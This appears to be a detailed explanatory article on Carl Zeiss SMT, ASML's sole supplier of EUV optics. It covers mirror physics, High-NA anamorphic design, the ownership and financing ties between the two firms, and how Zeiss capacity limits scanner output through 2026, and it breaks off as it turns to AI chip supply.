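# Carl Zeiss SMT: sole supplier of optics for ASML's EUV machines

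## From chipmaking lenses to EUV mirrors, 1968 to 2020

Carl Zeiss SMT GmbH, or Zeiss SMT, is the semiconductor business of the German optics group Zeiss. It is based in Oberkochen, a small town in southern Germany, and makes the optics inside lithography machines, also called scanners, which print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. It also sells tools that check and repair photomasks, as well as the laser components and inspection optics described in Zeiss' *Semiconductor Manufacturing Optics*.

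Zeiss SMT ships optics from Oberkochen to ASML in the Netherlands, which builds them into scanners. ASML sells the scanners to chip manufacturers such as TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea, which make the AI processors that firms like Nvidia design. For the finest layers of those processors, the manufacturers use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre). ASML is the only company that sells EUV scanners for chip production. *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024), a history from a Georgetown University research centre, names Zeiss as the supplier of all the optics in these scanners. Zeiss also makes optics for older scanners, which use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light at 248 or 193 nm. It estimates that about 80 percent of the world's microchips are made with ASML machines that contain its optics.

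### How a scanner prints a pattern

A scanner works much like a slide projector, except that it shrinks the picture. The slide is the photomask, a plate that carries the circuit pattern. An illuminator shapes the light and directs it onto the photomask, and the projection optics form an image one quarter the size on the wafer, which has a light-sensitive coating called photoresist. Each exposure covers a field of 26 by 33 millimetres, and then the wafer moves so that the next field can be exposed. A finished chip takes about 100 rounds of this process with different masks, according to *EUV Lithography*, the German Future Prize's account of its 2020 winners.

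How fine a pattern the optics can print depends on a formula that goes back to Ernst Abbe, Carl Zeiss's partner in the nineteenth century:

$$CD = k_1 \cdot \frac{\lambda}{NA}$$

CD is the half-pitch, half the distance from one line to the next in a dense row. λ is the wavelength, and NA, the numerical aperture, measures the range of angles from which the optics gather light. The factor k₁ covers everything else, such as the photoresist, the mask design and the directions from which light reaches the mask. It cannot go below 0.25 for a single exposure.

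*Status and outlook of EUV optics at ZEISS* (Kaumanns, Neumann et al., 2024) gives a k₁ of 0.32 for EUV optics with an NA of 0.33, which means a resolution of 0.32 × 13.5 / 0.33, or about 13 nm. The best DUV scanners, which fill the gap between lens and wafer with water, have an NA of 1.35 and a k₁ of 0.27, so their resolution is 0.27 × 193 / 1.35, or just under 39 nm. EUV's wavelength is fourteen times shorter, but its resolution is only three times finer because its NA is four times lower. DUV could not have improved much further, though, because its k₁ was already close to the minimum and water allows an NA only slightly above 1.35.

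Chipmakers can get around the DUV limit by splitting one layer across several exposures, but this takes more time and causes more defects. VerWey cites an ASML estimate that a 7 nm-generation chip takes nine lithography steps with EUV and 34 with DUV.

### Lenses for Telefunken, Philips and ASML

Zeiss made its first chipmaking lens in 1968, for a circuit printer at Telefunken, a German electronics firm. Zeiss' own accounts differ on how fine that lens could print. *History of lithography optics* gives 1.25 micrometres, Zeiss (2018) gives more than ten, and *Optics for EUV Lithography*, a slide deck by Sascha Migura of Zeiss SMT (2019), gives about 15. The coarser figures are more believable, since the same company history, *History of lithography optics*, describes a 1977 lens as the first that could produce one-micrometre structures. The American company David Mann used the 1977 lens in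 the first wafer stepper, a machine that exposes a wafer one field at a time.

In 1983 Zeiss delivered its first projection and illumination optics for a stepper from Philips, the Dutch electronics group. The following year, Philips turned its stepper work into a joint venture, now ASML. The venture's first machine was close to obsolete, and according to ASML (2004), the lenses from its initial supplier had too small a field and too little resolution. ASML dates its partnership with Zeiss to 1986. Zeiss's company history says the relationship became a strategic alliance in the 1992/93 financial year, but elsewhere Zeiss dates the strategic partnership to 1997, the year of the first framework agreement. A later contract, the ASML–SMT Business Agreement, describes the cooperation as "exclusive".

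In October 2001 Zeiss pooled its light, electron and ion optics in a separate company, Carl Zeiss SMT, in which ASML bought a minority stake in 2016. Its business was then large lenses. According to EPP Europe, a DUV projection lens of the 2000s held up to 20 glass elements, the largest more than 30 centimetres across, and stood 1.3 metres high and weighed over a ton. The immersion version that followed in 2007 became the Zeiss group's best-selling product. Nearly all of this expertise in glass was useless for the next generation, EUV, but the skill in shaping and measuring surfaces carried over.

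### Why EUV needs mirrors, and what they cost in light

A photon at 193 nm carries about 6.4 electronvolts of energy. A photon at 13.5 nm carries 92, enough to knock electrons out of the atoms of practically any material, so both glass and air absorb it. The optics must therefore be mirrors in a vacuum.

An ordinary mirror does not work either, because a bare surface facing the beam reflects almost no EUV light. Zeiss SMT coats its mirrors with alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, and each boundary between the two reflects a tiny share of the light. If one molybdenum-silicon pair is about half a wavelength thick, roughly 7 nm, light reflected from the next pair down travels one full wavelength further. Its crests then line up with those from the pair above, so the weak reflections add up. *The EUV alpha demo tool program at Carl Zeiss SMT AG* (Kürz, Bollinger and colleagues, 2004)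 describes a stack of 50 such pairs. More pairs would hardly help, because molybdenum and silicon also absorb EUV light and little of it reaches the bottom. Migura gives a reflectivity above 67 percent, and Zeiss' *The light behind the digital age* gives up to 70. The mirror absorbs the remaining 30 percent or so as heat.

A laser turns a droplet of tin into plasma, which emits EUV light. A large curved mirror, the collector, focuses the light on the entrance of the illuminator. There a mirror made of many small facets splits the beam and overlaps the parts at the mask to even out the brightness. A second faceted mirror sets the angles at which the light arrives. By tilting facets, the machine can change the pattern of angles without blocking any of the beam. The mask is also a multilayer mirror, with the circuit drawn on it in absorbing material. The light must strike it at about 6 degrees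 from the perpendicular so that the outgoing beam clears the incoming one. Six more mirrors, the projection optics, then form the image on the wafer. For an NA of 0.33, the illuminator weighs 1.5 tons and the projection optics weigh 2 tons.

With 70 percent reflectivity, the six projection mirrors pass

$$0.7^6 \approx 0.12$$

or 12 percent of the light that leaves the mask. This fits the ceiling of 15 percent that Es'kin and Ivanov (2026), in *A Two-Mirror Faceted Projection System for EUV Lithography*, give for conventional designs. Over the whole path it gets much worse. Shintake (2024), in *Can we improve the energy efficiency of EUV lithography?*, counts four illuminator mirrors and six projection mirrors, takes a more cautious 65 percent for each, and arrives at 0.65¹⁰, about 1.3 percent. Adding the mask makes eleven reflections, which leave 2 percent of the light at the optimistic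 reflectivity and 0.9 percent at the cautious one. These losses compound, so small gains in the coating are worth a lot: going from 67 to 68 percent on all eleven surfaces would put nearly a fifth more light on the wafer.

The projector uses six mirrors because each additional mirror gives the designer another surface for correcting image errors. Two mirrors can form a sharp image, but only over a tiny field or at a low NA. Shintake, a physicist in Okinawa, proposes a two-mirror projector with a two-mirror illuminator that would pass 18 percent of the light, by his estimate thirteen times more than today's design. His version with a 20-millimetre field, which exists as a computer simulation, has an NA of 0.2 and a resolution of 24 nm.

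### Shaping and measuring a mirror

Zeiss SMT grinds a mirror blank, polishes it under computer control, and measures it. It then corrects the remaining errors with an ion beam that knocks atoms off the high spots. It measures the mirror again and repeats the cycle as needed before coating the surface.

Kürz and colleagues distinguish surface errors by size. Errors in the overall shape, or figure, distort the image. Ripples of intermediate width scatter light into places that should stay dark, an effect engineers call flare. The finest roughness scatters light out of the system altogether. Meeting the limits for all three on one surface is difficult because a small polishing tool that corrects the figure can leave ripples.

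Migura's figures show how the tolerances tightened over successive sets of optics. The errors are root-mean-square (rms) averages in picometres (pm, thousandths of a nanometre).

| Optics | NA | Field on wafer (mm) | Figure | Mid-scale ripples | Fine roughness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micro Exposure Tool | 0.30 | 0.6 × 0.2 | 350 | 250 | 300 |
| Alpha Demo Tool | 0.25 | 26 × 33 | 250 | 200 | 250 |
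| Starlith 3100 | 0.25 | 26 × 33 | 140 | 130 | 150 |
| Starlith 3300 and 3400 | 0.33 | 26 × 33 | under 50 | under 80 | under 100 |

A silicon atom is a little over 200 pm across, so 50 pm is about a quarter of an atom. The figure can be smaller than an atom because it is an average over patches containing vast numbers of atoms. Zeiss often illustrates it by enlarging the mirror to the size of Germany, where the highest mountain would be 0.1 millimetres tall. The scaling is right for a mirror 450 millimetres wide, since 50 pm grows to about 95 micrometres. But 50 pm is the average deviation, not the height of the highest peak, so the comparison makes the mirror sound somewhat smoother than it is.

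Errors in a mirror's shape must be measured before they can be corrected, and the measuring is probably as hard to copy as the polishing. Zeiss SMT measures the shape with interferometers, which compare light reflected from the mirror with a reference beam. In 2004 Kürz and colleagues reported that measurements agreed to within 40 to 60 pm when the set-up was repeated. By 2018 they agreed to within about 20 pm, according to Migura (2018) in *Optics for EUV Lithography*.

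Zeiss SMT then coats the mirrors, holding layer thickness to within 0.2 percent, or 14 pm for a 7 nm pair of layers. It also limits the mechanical stress in the coating, which could otherwise bend the glass. Once in the machine, the mirrors must hold their position. Migura states that their tilt control would keep a beam reflected to the moon within 20 centimetres of its target.

### From the 1995 workshop to volume production

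On 13 and 14 November 1995 Zeiss hosted Europe's first EUV workshop in Oberkochen. Hiroo Kinoshita of the Japanese telephone company NTT had presented the first EUV images in 1986, but most of his audience did not believe him. EUV still had few backers in the industry in the 1990s. In 1997 a task force of SEMATECH, the American chip industry's research consortium, ranked it fourth among the candidates to succeed DUV, and SEMATECH's workshop survey that year classed the optics as a potential showstopper.

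Zeiss began with a research instrument, the two-mirror Micro Exposure Tool, which it developed from mid-1999 with the Lawrence Livermore and Lawrence Berkeley national laboratories in the United States. Its field was smaller than a grain of rice, but the mirrors were still hard to make. Kürz reported in *Optics for EUV Lithography* (2000) that partway through production, one of them had a figure error of 1.6 nm, against a target of 0.35 nm.

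The Alpha Demo Tool was the first to expose a full-size field, which required six aspheric mirrors. Four of the mirrors had reached their final specification by November 2004, and in 2006 ASML shipped prototype scanners to research centres in Belgium and New York State. The Starlith 3100 had the same numerical aperture but much better mirror surfaces, and went into the pre-production machines that ASML began shipping in 2010.

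For the Starlith 3300 Zeiss SMT raised the NA to 0.33. Lowisch, Kürz and colleagues (2012), in *Optics for the NXE:3300*, explain that the six-mirror layout could stretch that far, but with larger mirrors and curves that departed about five times more steeply from a sphere. This was the first EUV design to enter series production, in 2012. Its successor, the Starlith 3400, had the same NA and yet took the resolution from 18 nm to 13. The gain was all in k₁, which dropped from 0.44 to 0.32, and a new illuminator did much of the work. It could squeeze the light into half as large a share of the available angles without losing any, and a narrow choice of angles gives fine lines more contrast. (The larger High-NA optics, at 0.55, followed in 2023.)

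EUV optics were in series production in 2012, but chips made with them were not. VerWey describes the light source as the last major technical hurdle at that point, and ASML took years to overcome it, helped by its acquisition of the light-source maker Cymer. The mirrors therefore do not appear to have been what delayed EUV for most of the 2010s. Samsung and TSMC moved their leading production to EUV from 2018, and phones with the resulting chips were on the mass market by autumn 2019. By June 2019 ASML had 40 of its NXE:3400 scanners in the field, and Zeiss sold more than €650 million of EUV optics that year.

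### Why no second supplier emerged

Nikon could also make these optics. It and Canon led the world in lithography sales in the mid-1990s, and both pursued EUV. *Development of EUV lithography tools at Nikon* (Murakami, Oshino and colleagues, 2008) describes a complete scanner called EUV1, with an NA of 0.25, that resolved 32 nm patterns across the full field and 25 nm lines at the centre. This was about two years after ASML shipped its own prototypes, and Nikon was running equipment to make and measure the optics.

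US policy put the Japanese firms at a disadvantage. In 1997 Intel and other chipmakers formed EUV LLC, a consortium that paid for EUV research at the American national laboratories. The US government prevented it from licensing the results to Japanese lithography companies, and the consortium's former head, quoted by VerWey, later blamed this for the lack of a "robust competitive environment". ASML joined in 1999 after promising, among other things, to build a factory in the United States. It also ran a parallel European research programme with Zeiss.

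The American alternative disappeared when ASML bought SVG Lithography, the last American scanner maker, in 2001. The US government made ASML sell SVG's Tinsley Laboratories, an optics firm that had worked on the Hubble telescope and, in the 1990s, on early EUV imaging. The sale separated Tinsley from the one American company that might have put its mirrors into a scanner.

After that, cost decided the outcome. Suppliers had quoted $15 to $20 million for an EUV machine in 2001, but the pre-production model of 2010 cost $120 million. Fortune (2024) reports that Canon had given up on EUV by 2009 and later turned to nanoimprint, which stamps the pattern onto the wafer. VerWey writes that Nikon quit in 2011 because of the cost. Tom's Hardware dates Nikon's exit to 2008, but this is hard to reconcile with Nikon still presenting EUV as an option for 16 nm and beyond at a 2011 symposium. Nikon still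 makes DUV scanners and plans a new model for its 2028 financial year.

Patents only partly explain why Zeiss is the sole supplier. In December 2007, ASML and Zeiss signed a cross-licence with Canon that gave Canon rights to Zeiss's lithography patents but did not include any transfer of technology (ASML, 2007). Canon still left the EUV race. It lacked the practical knowledge to build what the patents covered and a reason to keep paying to acquire that knowledge.

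Zeiss funded its EUV work for 17 years before series production began. Dieter Kurz, who chaired both the company's supervisory board and the trustees of the foundation that owns the group, said the foundation's ownership made this patience possible. His roles meant he was not a neutral judge, but a company with impatient shareholders might well have stopped. German, Dutch and European public funding also helped.

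Nikon and Canon had developed EUV optics for their own scanners, so they abandoned the optics when they abandoned the scanners. A newcomer today would have to spend a decade or more developing mirrors and measuring machines, and would then have only one possible customer, ASML, which is already tied to Zeiss SMT. This seems enough to explain why there is no second supplier, even if Zeiss SMT knows nothing that others couldn't learn.

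### The 2020 German Future Prize

On 25 November 2020, Germany's president, Frank-Walter Steinmeier, gave the German Future Prize, worth €250,000, to Peter Kürz of Zeiss SMT, Michael Kösters of the laser maker Trumpf and Sergiy Yulin of the Fraunhofer Institute for Applied Optics and Precision Engineering (Fraunhofer IOF) in Jena.

Zeiss SMT built the mirror system and the mechanics that hold it still, with Fraunhofer IOF as its research partner for the multilayer coatings. Trumpf built the drive laser, a carbon dioxide laser with an average power of 30 kilowatts. ASML developed the light source, in which 50,000 droplets of tin a second fly through a vacuum chamber and the laser hits each one twice. The first pulse makes the droplet swell, and the second, at full power, turns it into plasma at around 220,000 °C, which gives off the EUV light.

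The prize did not recognize every institute that helped develop the coatings. Fraunhofer IWS's *Review on the award of the German Future Prize 2020* (2020) notes that two sister institutes, IWS and ILT, also contributed, and VerWey credits IWS and Zeiss with early breakthroughs on coatings in 2000. Kürz himself said in the 2004 presentation with his colleagues that Zeiss had developed its coating technology with FOM Rijnhuizen, a Dutch physics institute, which coated one of the first projection mirrors for the Alpha Demo Tool.

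By 2020, an EUV scanner depended on at least two German companies that ASML could not easily replace, Zeiss SMT and Trumpf. Fraunhofer IOF's *ZEISS, TRUMPF and Fraunhofer research team awarded the Deutscher Zukunftspreis 2020* carries a joint announcement in which the winners described Trumpf's laser as having no economical alternative for making EUV light.

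## ASML's 2016 stake, the company's ownership and High-NA optics, 2016 to 2026

On 3 November 2016 ASML agreed to buy 24.9 percent of Zeiss SMT for €1 billion in cash. According to ASML (2016), it also promised about €760 million over the next six years: €220 million for research and development and €540 million for capital spending and the supply chain. The aim was to develop new EUV optics with an NA above 0.5. The final design has an NA of 0.55 and is called High-NA, and the older 0.33 optics are now called Low-NA.

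ASML paid the €1 billion to the Zeiss group for the shares, a price that valued Zeiss SMT at about €4 billion. Only the €760 million was for Zeiss SMT's own work. ASML sold a €750 million bond three weeks later, partly to pay for the stake (ASML, 2016). Competition authorities in Germany, South Korea and China had cleared the deal by 28 June 2017 (ASML, 2017).

### Why ASML paid for its supplier's research

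Zeiss SMT had little reason to take on High-NA alone. In late 2016 chipmakers were still two years from their first EUV production, so two decades of work on EUV mirrors had earned little back. High-NA required larger mirrors and new measuring machines for a product only ASML could buy. The design was also still undecided, and days before the deal ASML's technology chief, Martin van den Brink, had shown investors several possible concepts, according to *ASML buys billion-euro stake in Zeiss subsidiary* (2016).

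ASML had more to gain. Van den Brink argued that without High-NA, chipmakers would have to split their finest layers across several Low-NA exposures, which is complex and expensive. ASML also gets some of its money back through an annual dividend from Zeiss SMT. The two companies agreed to take ASML's contributions into account when setting the price of the new optics, so part of the support works like an advance on the purchase price. ASML's research funding for High-NA has since fallen from €67.6 million in 2023 to €22.5 million in 2025, as expected when a product leaves development.

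### The foundation at the top

The Carl Zeiss Foundation, which Ernst Abbe set up in 1889, owns all of Carl Zeiss AG, the parent company of the Zeiss group. It also owns the glassmaker Schott. Carl Zeiss AG is the ultimate parent of a holding company, Carl Zeiss SMT Holding GmbH & Co. KG, which owns all of Zeiss SMT. ASML owns 24.9 percent of this holding company, and the Zeiss group owns the remaining 75.1 percent.

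The foundation's statute (Carl-Zeiss-Stiftung, 2024) allows it to sell shares in Carl Zeiss AG only if a sale is necessary to save the company from a threat to its existence. Zeiss states that sales are prohibited, without mentioning this exception. The statute also bars outsiders from buying into the company and the foundation from giving up sole control in any other way. A sale under the exception needs the agreement of every member of two bodies: the Foundation Administration, made up of the ministers responsible for universities in Baden-Württemberg and Thuringia, and the Shareholder Council, which votes the foundation's shares.

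Changing the statute would be hard too. The ministers may amend it only if circumstances have made a provision unworkable or contrary to the founder's intentions, and the state's supervisory authority must approve. Any employee of Carl Zeiss AG can challenge an amendment in court, as can Abbe's descendants in Germany to the third generation. The ban on selling is not on the statute's list of unalterable provisions, but the foundation's purpose of continuing to run the two companies is, so a court could well strike down an amendment that allowed an ordinary sale.

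A hostile takeover of Carl Zeiss AG is therefore practically impossible. Zeiss SMT has less protection, because the statute's German text lets Carl Zeiss AG sell shares in its subsidiaries, a phrase the English translation omits. That clause's only limit is that the group must not become a mere financial holding company. The 2016 deal was a sale of this kind, and the ban on selling Carl Zeiss AG would not prevent a larger one. Carl Zeiss AG would still have to agree to the sale. The chair of the Shareholder Council sits on its supervisory board and normally leads it, so the foundation would have a strong influence on the decision. Competition authorities probably would too, including China's, which reviewed even the minority stake.

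The same statute helps explain why Zeiss could be patient about EUV and still welcome ASML's money. The foundation can take at most 14 percent of Carl Zeiss AG's annual profit, and the rest stays in the business. But Carl Zeiss AG cannot issue shares to outsiders to raise money unless its survival is at stake, and the foundation may not take on financial obligations for it. Selling part of a subsidiary was one of the few ways to raise outside capital without borrowing.

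### Influence without control

ASML says it has "significant influence" over the holding company, an accounting term for having a say in a company's decisions without controlling it. Some of this influence comes from contracts that require both ASML and Zeiss SMT to approve certain investments in the lithography business and the requirements for the products Zeiss SMT supplies. The 24.9 percent stake itself gives ASML less power. In most German companies, a shareholder with more than 25 percent of the votes can block changes to the articles of association.

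ASML also classes the holding company as a variable interest entity, a company in which voting rights are a poor guide to who gains or loses from the business. ASML's voting rights do not match its economic interest, and nearly everything the holding company does involves ASML or is done on its behalf. Accountants decide whether to treat such a company as a subsidiary by asking who directs the activities that matter most to its results. ASML says it does not have the power to direct them, so it does not include Zeiss SMT in its accounts as a subsidiary. It still bears much of the risk, because it could lose the value of its stake and the money it has lent or paid in advance if Zeiss SMT got into trouble.

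### How High-NA optics work

The resolution formula from the first section shows what the higher NA gains. With a k₁ of 0.33, which Kaumanns and colleagues give for High-NA, it is

$$CD = 0.33 \cdot \frac{13.5}{0.55} \approx 8 \text{ nm}$$

compared with 13 nm for Low-NA. Features can be about 1.67 times smaller in each direction, so 1.67², or nearly three, times as many fit in the same area. This is where Zeiss' claim of three times more transistors comes from. It is an upper limit, since it assumes that everything on the chip shrinks equally.

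A larger NA causes a problem at the photomask, where the incoming and outgoing light must not overlap. Each beam is a cone around an axis that leans about 6 degrees from the perpendicular, one to each side. The width of the cone depends on the NA at the wafer and on how much the optics shrink the picture:

$$\sin \theta = \frac{NA}{\text{reduction}}$$

Here θ is the angle between the cone's axis and its edge. If θ is larger than the tilt of the axis, the two cones overlap.

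| NA | Reduction | θ | Lean of the axis | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 4× | 4.7° | 6° | Cones stay apart |
| 0.55 | 4× | 7.9° | 6° | Cones overlap |
| 0.55 | 8× | 3.9° | 5.4° | Cones stay apart |

Leaning the axes further would also separate the cones, but the raised pattern on the mask would then cast longer shadows and blur the image. Zeiss SMT instead doubled the reduction to 8×, but only in the scan direction, in which the mask moves during an exposure, because the light also leans in that direction. The cones cannot overlap in the perpendicular direction, so the reduction there stays at 4×. Optics that shrink a picture by different amounts in two directions are called anamorphic, like the lenses used for widescreen films. The mask pattern has to be stretched to twice its normal length in the scan direction so that it prints with the correct proportions on the wafer.

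The drawback is a smaller field. A standard mask has room for a pattern of 104 by 132 millimetres, which a 4× reduction shrinks to the usual 26 by 33. With an 8× reduction in the long direction, the field is 26 by 16.5 millimetres, or 429 square millimetres instead of 858. The scanner needs about twice as many exposures to cover a wafer, and a chip larger than half the old field no longer fits in a single exposure. This affects the largest AI processors, which take up nearly the whole of the old field. Chipmakers can design such chips to fit the smaller field or expose them in two halves and stitch the halves together. ASML (2026) and Intel are also promoting masks of 6 by 12 inches, twice the present length, which would restore the full field but require new equipment throughout the mask industry.

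The last two mirrors in the projection optics have openings in the middle for the beam to pass through. Without these openings, the mirrors would have to sit further to the side to clear the beam, and at this NA the light would strike them at steep and widely varying angles. Multilayer mirrors reflect well only over a narrow range of angles, so they would absorb much more of the light. The openings keep the angles small, but the light at the centre of the cone does not reach the image.

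### Building and measuring them

According to Zeiss' *High-NA-EUV* (2024), the projection optics have more than 40,000 parts and weigh about 12 tons, and the illuminator has around 25,000 parts and weighs 6 tons. The projection optics are about six times as heavy as the Low-NA version, and the illuminator about four times as heavy. A High-NA mirror is about twice as large as a current EUV mirror and ten times as heavy, and takes around a year to make, according to Zeiss' *More light for more details*.

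The larger mirrors also have to be steadier. Kaumanns and colleagues report that the mirrors' tilt is controlled to better than 0.1 nanoradians. At that precision, a beam reflected to the moon would stay within 8 centimetres of its target, compared with 20 centimetres for the earlier optics.

No existing machine could measure such mirrors, so Zeiss SMT and ASML developed one alongside the optics. It holds the mirror in a vacuum chamber five metres across and weighs 150 tons, compared with 165 tons for the whole High-NA scanner, according to Intel (2024). Zeiss calls the measuring machine the most complex it has ever built. A rival would need a similar machine, so High-NA has made Zeiss SMT even harder to replace.

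### From first delivery to factory use

Zeiss SMT shipped the first High-NA illuminator in March 2023 and the first projection optics that July. ASML delivered the first High-NA scanner in December, and Intel finished assembling it in Oregon in April 2024. The second model, the EXE:5200B, followed in April 2025. ASML's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives its speed as 175 wafers an hour, 60 percent more than the first model's.

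By the end of 2025 chipmakers had run more than 400,000 wafers on High-NA scanners. In July 2026 Intel became the first to use them to make a logic chip in volume, according to ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026). Intel uses them to print some layers of some Panther Lake laptop processors, and the yield, the share of working chips, matches that of Low-NA scanners. ASML had not expected High-NA to start supporting volume production until 2027, though Zeiss had earlier hoped for 2025.

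High-NA is in factory use, but so far on a small scale. In September 2026 Intel passed one million wafers processed on High-NA machines. Amir (2026), in *Intel says it has already passed a million High-NA EUV wafers*, reports that this was about three-quarters of the world total. The worldwide figure would then be about 1.3 million, three times as many as at the end of 2025. Intel's million includes wafers for testing and research, and a single EXE:5200B running nonstop at full speed would process as many in eight months.

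Intel's production shows that the optics work in a factory, but not that they save money, because Intel can print the same layers on Low-NA scanners. Cutress (2026), in *Intel Starts Shipping High-NA EUV Silicon*, explains that Intel is using High-NA on a process that does not need it to gain experience for its later 14A generation, which is meant to rely on High-NA more. This seems sensible, since Intel lost years by adopting EUV too late.

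### Is it worth the price?

TSMC makes most of the leading AI processors. In April 2026 its deputy co-chief operating officer, Kevin Zhang, said the company had no current plans to adopt High-NA scanners, which cost more than €350 million each, and called them "very, very expensive", The Edge Singapore reports. TSMC does not expect to need them even for the A13 and A12 processes it plans for 2029. It has bought some for research, and its chief executive, C.C. Wei, says cost is the only thing keeping them out of mass production, according to TrendForce.

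Cutress reports an estimate, based on work at IBM, that one High-NA exposure costs about two and a half times as much as a Low-NA one. A High-NA scanner has a list price of about $380 million and handles 175 wafers an hour, while a Low-NA scanner lists at about $200 million and handles 220. That makes High-NA 2.4 times as expensive for the same output. On these figures, one High-NA exposure costs more than two Low-NA exposures but less than three. Cutress also cites the research firm SemiAnalysis, which expects High-NA to become the cheaper choice for most layers only around 2030.

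TechInsights' *Hi-NA too expensive?* argues that lithography machines have doubled in price with each new generation since the 1980s, and that a machine that doubles the density of a chip is worth twice as much. This is a fair defense of the price, but TSMC already owns many Low-NA scanners and has little reason to pay for the extra density as long as two exposures on those will do. The case for High-NA will improve as chipmakers reach layers that need three Low-NA exposures. The memory chipmaker SK hynix installed a High-NA scanner in late 2025, and Samsung is also working with the technology.

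If TSMC keeps to its plans, the AI processors it makes will depend on Zeiss SMT's Low-NA optics until at least 2029. A shortage of High-NA optics before then would hurt Intel's plans much more than it would hurt the supply of AI chips.

### Beyond 0.55

Zeiss SMT is also looking at optics with an NA of 0.75 or more, sometimes called Hyper-NA. At 0.75 and the same k₁, the resolution would be about 6 nm. In June 2024 Kaumanns and colleagues listed this as early research with no delivery date, and neither Zeiss nor ASML has announced a product since. The photomask would be a problem again, because at 0.75 even an 8× reduction gives a cone of 5.4 degrees. This is the same angle as the tilt of the High-NA axis, so the incoming and outgoing light would touch.

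In the nearer term, Zeiss SMT is working on a better illuminator for High-NA. The current one can concentrate its light into about 20 percent of the available angles without losing much of it, and the new version would narrow that to 10 percent. The same kind of change improved the resolution of the Low-NA optics in the 2010s without a larger NA. The roadmap of the Belgian research centre imec shows chipmakers using High-NA well into the 2030s, which leaves time for such improvements.

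## How Zeiss SMT's capacity limits ASML's output, 2021 to 2026

ASML's *Strategic report* (2026), part of its annual report for 2025, lists as a risk that the production capacity of Zeiss SMT, its only supplier of optics, limits the number of lithography systems ASML can make. Zeiss SMT can build only a limited number of optical columns, ASML's term for a scanner's complete optical assembly, and only by using its facilities in Oberkochen and in Wetzlar, a town north of Frankfurt. If Zeiss SMT ended the relationship or could not make optics for a prolonged period, ASML writes, "we would effectively cease to be able to conduct our business".

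The warning about a long stoppage is hard to dispute, even though companies have legal reasons to describe their risks in strong terms. But Zeiss SMT's capacity limits ASML's output only when customers want more scanners than it allows. ASML sold 53 Low-NA EUV scanners in 2023, 42 in 2024 and 44 in 2025. Zeiss SMT had already supplied enough optics for 53 in a year, so a lack of optics probably did not hold down sales in 2024 and 2025. Weaker demand is a better explanation. In 2026, demand for AI chips increased orders for scanners, and Zeiss SMT's capacity began to limit ASML's output.

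### How ASML pays for more optics

Only ASML buys Zeiss SMT's optical columns, so every new hall for making them is a risk for Zeiss SMT. ASML reduces that risk by paying much of the cost, as it did for the development of High-NA.

ASML and Zeiss SMT's framework agreement of September 2021, effective from the start of that year, ties each year's optics prices to how well both companies do in lithography that year. If Zeiss SMT's free cash flow, roughly the cash left after investment, is at risk of falling below an agreed minimum, ASML may have to pay more in advance. ASML must also lend Zeiss SMT money when the investments needed for lithography exceed a set threshold. Under the 2021 terms, these loans ran for ten years at no more than 1 percent interest, with no repayments in the first three. Carl Zeiss AG guarantees them.

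In May 2025 the companies made the terms more generous. New loans for buildings and equipment carry no interest, and the companies expect repayment over either 7 or 15 years. After a three-year grace period, Zeiss SMT pays quarterly instalments that rise and fall with its revenue, within agreed limits. If ASML cuts its orders, Zeiss SMT has less revenue and repays more slowly, so ASML bears more of the cost if the new capacity proves too large. This seems reasonable, since Zeiss SMT is building to meet ASML's plans. ASML also agreed to lend Zeiss SMT money interest-free for one year at a time to help it meet its supply obligations.

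ASML lent Zeiss SMT €444 million in July 2025 but valued the loan at €333 million at the end of the year. The difference reflects the interest ASML gave up, and ASML treats most of it as an advance payment for optics. Zeiss SMT owed ASML €1.91 billion in loans at the end of 2025, up from €1.44 billion a year earlier. ASML had a further €1.19 billion in advance payments outstanding, which it recovers through later deliveries.

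Zeiss SMT borrows from ASML despite being profitable. Its holding company earned €1.3 billion on sales of €5 billion in the year to September 2025, but it pays out most of its profit. ASML received €546 million in dividends on its 24.9 percent stake over 2024 and 2025. If the Zeiss group received dividends in proportion to its own stake, the total was about €2.2 billion, nearly all the holding company's profit for its last two financial years. ASML's loans therefore pay for buildings and machines that Zeiss SMT could have partly financed from its own earnings. ASML presumably accepts this because a shortage of optics would cost it far more than the interest.

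ASML's purchases from Zeiss SMT's holding company and its subsidiaries grew from €3.33 billion in 2023 to €3.95 billion in 2024 and €4.41 billion in 2025. These purchases cover optics for both EUV and DUV scanners, and probably also spare parts and optics for scanners that ASML had not yet sold. The cost of optics per EUV scanner therefore can't be found by dividing the 2025 figure by the 48 EUV scanners ASML sold that year, which gives €92 million. ASML also sold 279 DUV and older systems in 2025, including some used ones. Purchases are also a poor guide to the number of optical columns, since they rose by a third from 2023 to 2025 while EUV sales fell from 53 scanners to 48.

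### From 44 scanners to 110

In July 2026 ASML (2026) put its capacity for that year at about 65 Low-NA scanners. It planned to add 30 percent for 2027 and was looking into another 30 percent for 2028:

$$65 \times 1.3 \approx 85 \qquad\qquad 65 \times 1.3 \times 1.3 \approx 110$$

| Year | Low-NA EUV | High-NA EUV | What the figures count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 53 | 0 | Scanners sold |
| 2024 | 42 | 2 | Scanners sold |
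| 2025 | 44 | 4 | Scanners sold |
| 2026 | about 65 | no figure | Capacity |
| 2027 | about 85 | no figure | Planned capacity |
| 2028 | about 110 | no figure | Capacity under study |

The sales and capacity figures are not quite comparable, because ASML counts some scanners as sold only after the customer has accepted them. Still, 110 would be two and a half times the number sold in 2025. ASML has in mind the same percentage increases for its DUV immersion scanners, which print through water, from about 130 in 2026 to 170 and then 220. Zeiss SMT would have to expand its production of lenses and mirrors at the same time.

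On 14 October 2026, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that the supply planned for 2027 and 2028 would not fully meet demand. Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026) adds that some customers already want to place orders for 2029 and 2030, and that ASML is looking for ways to exceed the 30 percent increase planned for 2028. Fouquet did not blame Zeiss SMT or any other supplier for the shortfall.

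ASML can also get more wafers out of each scanner. Its current Low-NA model exposes up to 230 wafers an hour, 44 percent more than the previous model's 160. ASML is also expanding the range of upgrades it sells for scanners already in factories. Chipmakers' EUV capacity can therefore grow faster than the number of optical columns, though probably not fast enough to make up for a large shortage of them.

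### How many AI chips one scanner makes

Dylan Patel, who heads the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, argued on the Dwarkesh Podcast in March 2026 that ASML will be the main constraint on the growth of AI computing by 2030. He measures AI chips by the electricity they use. His example is one gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin processors, which use about as much power as a large nuclear reactor supplies.

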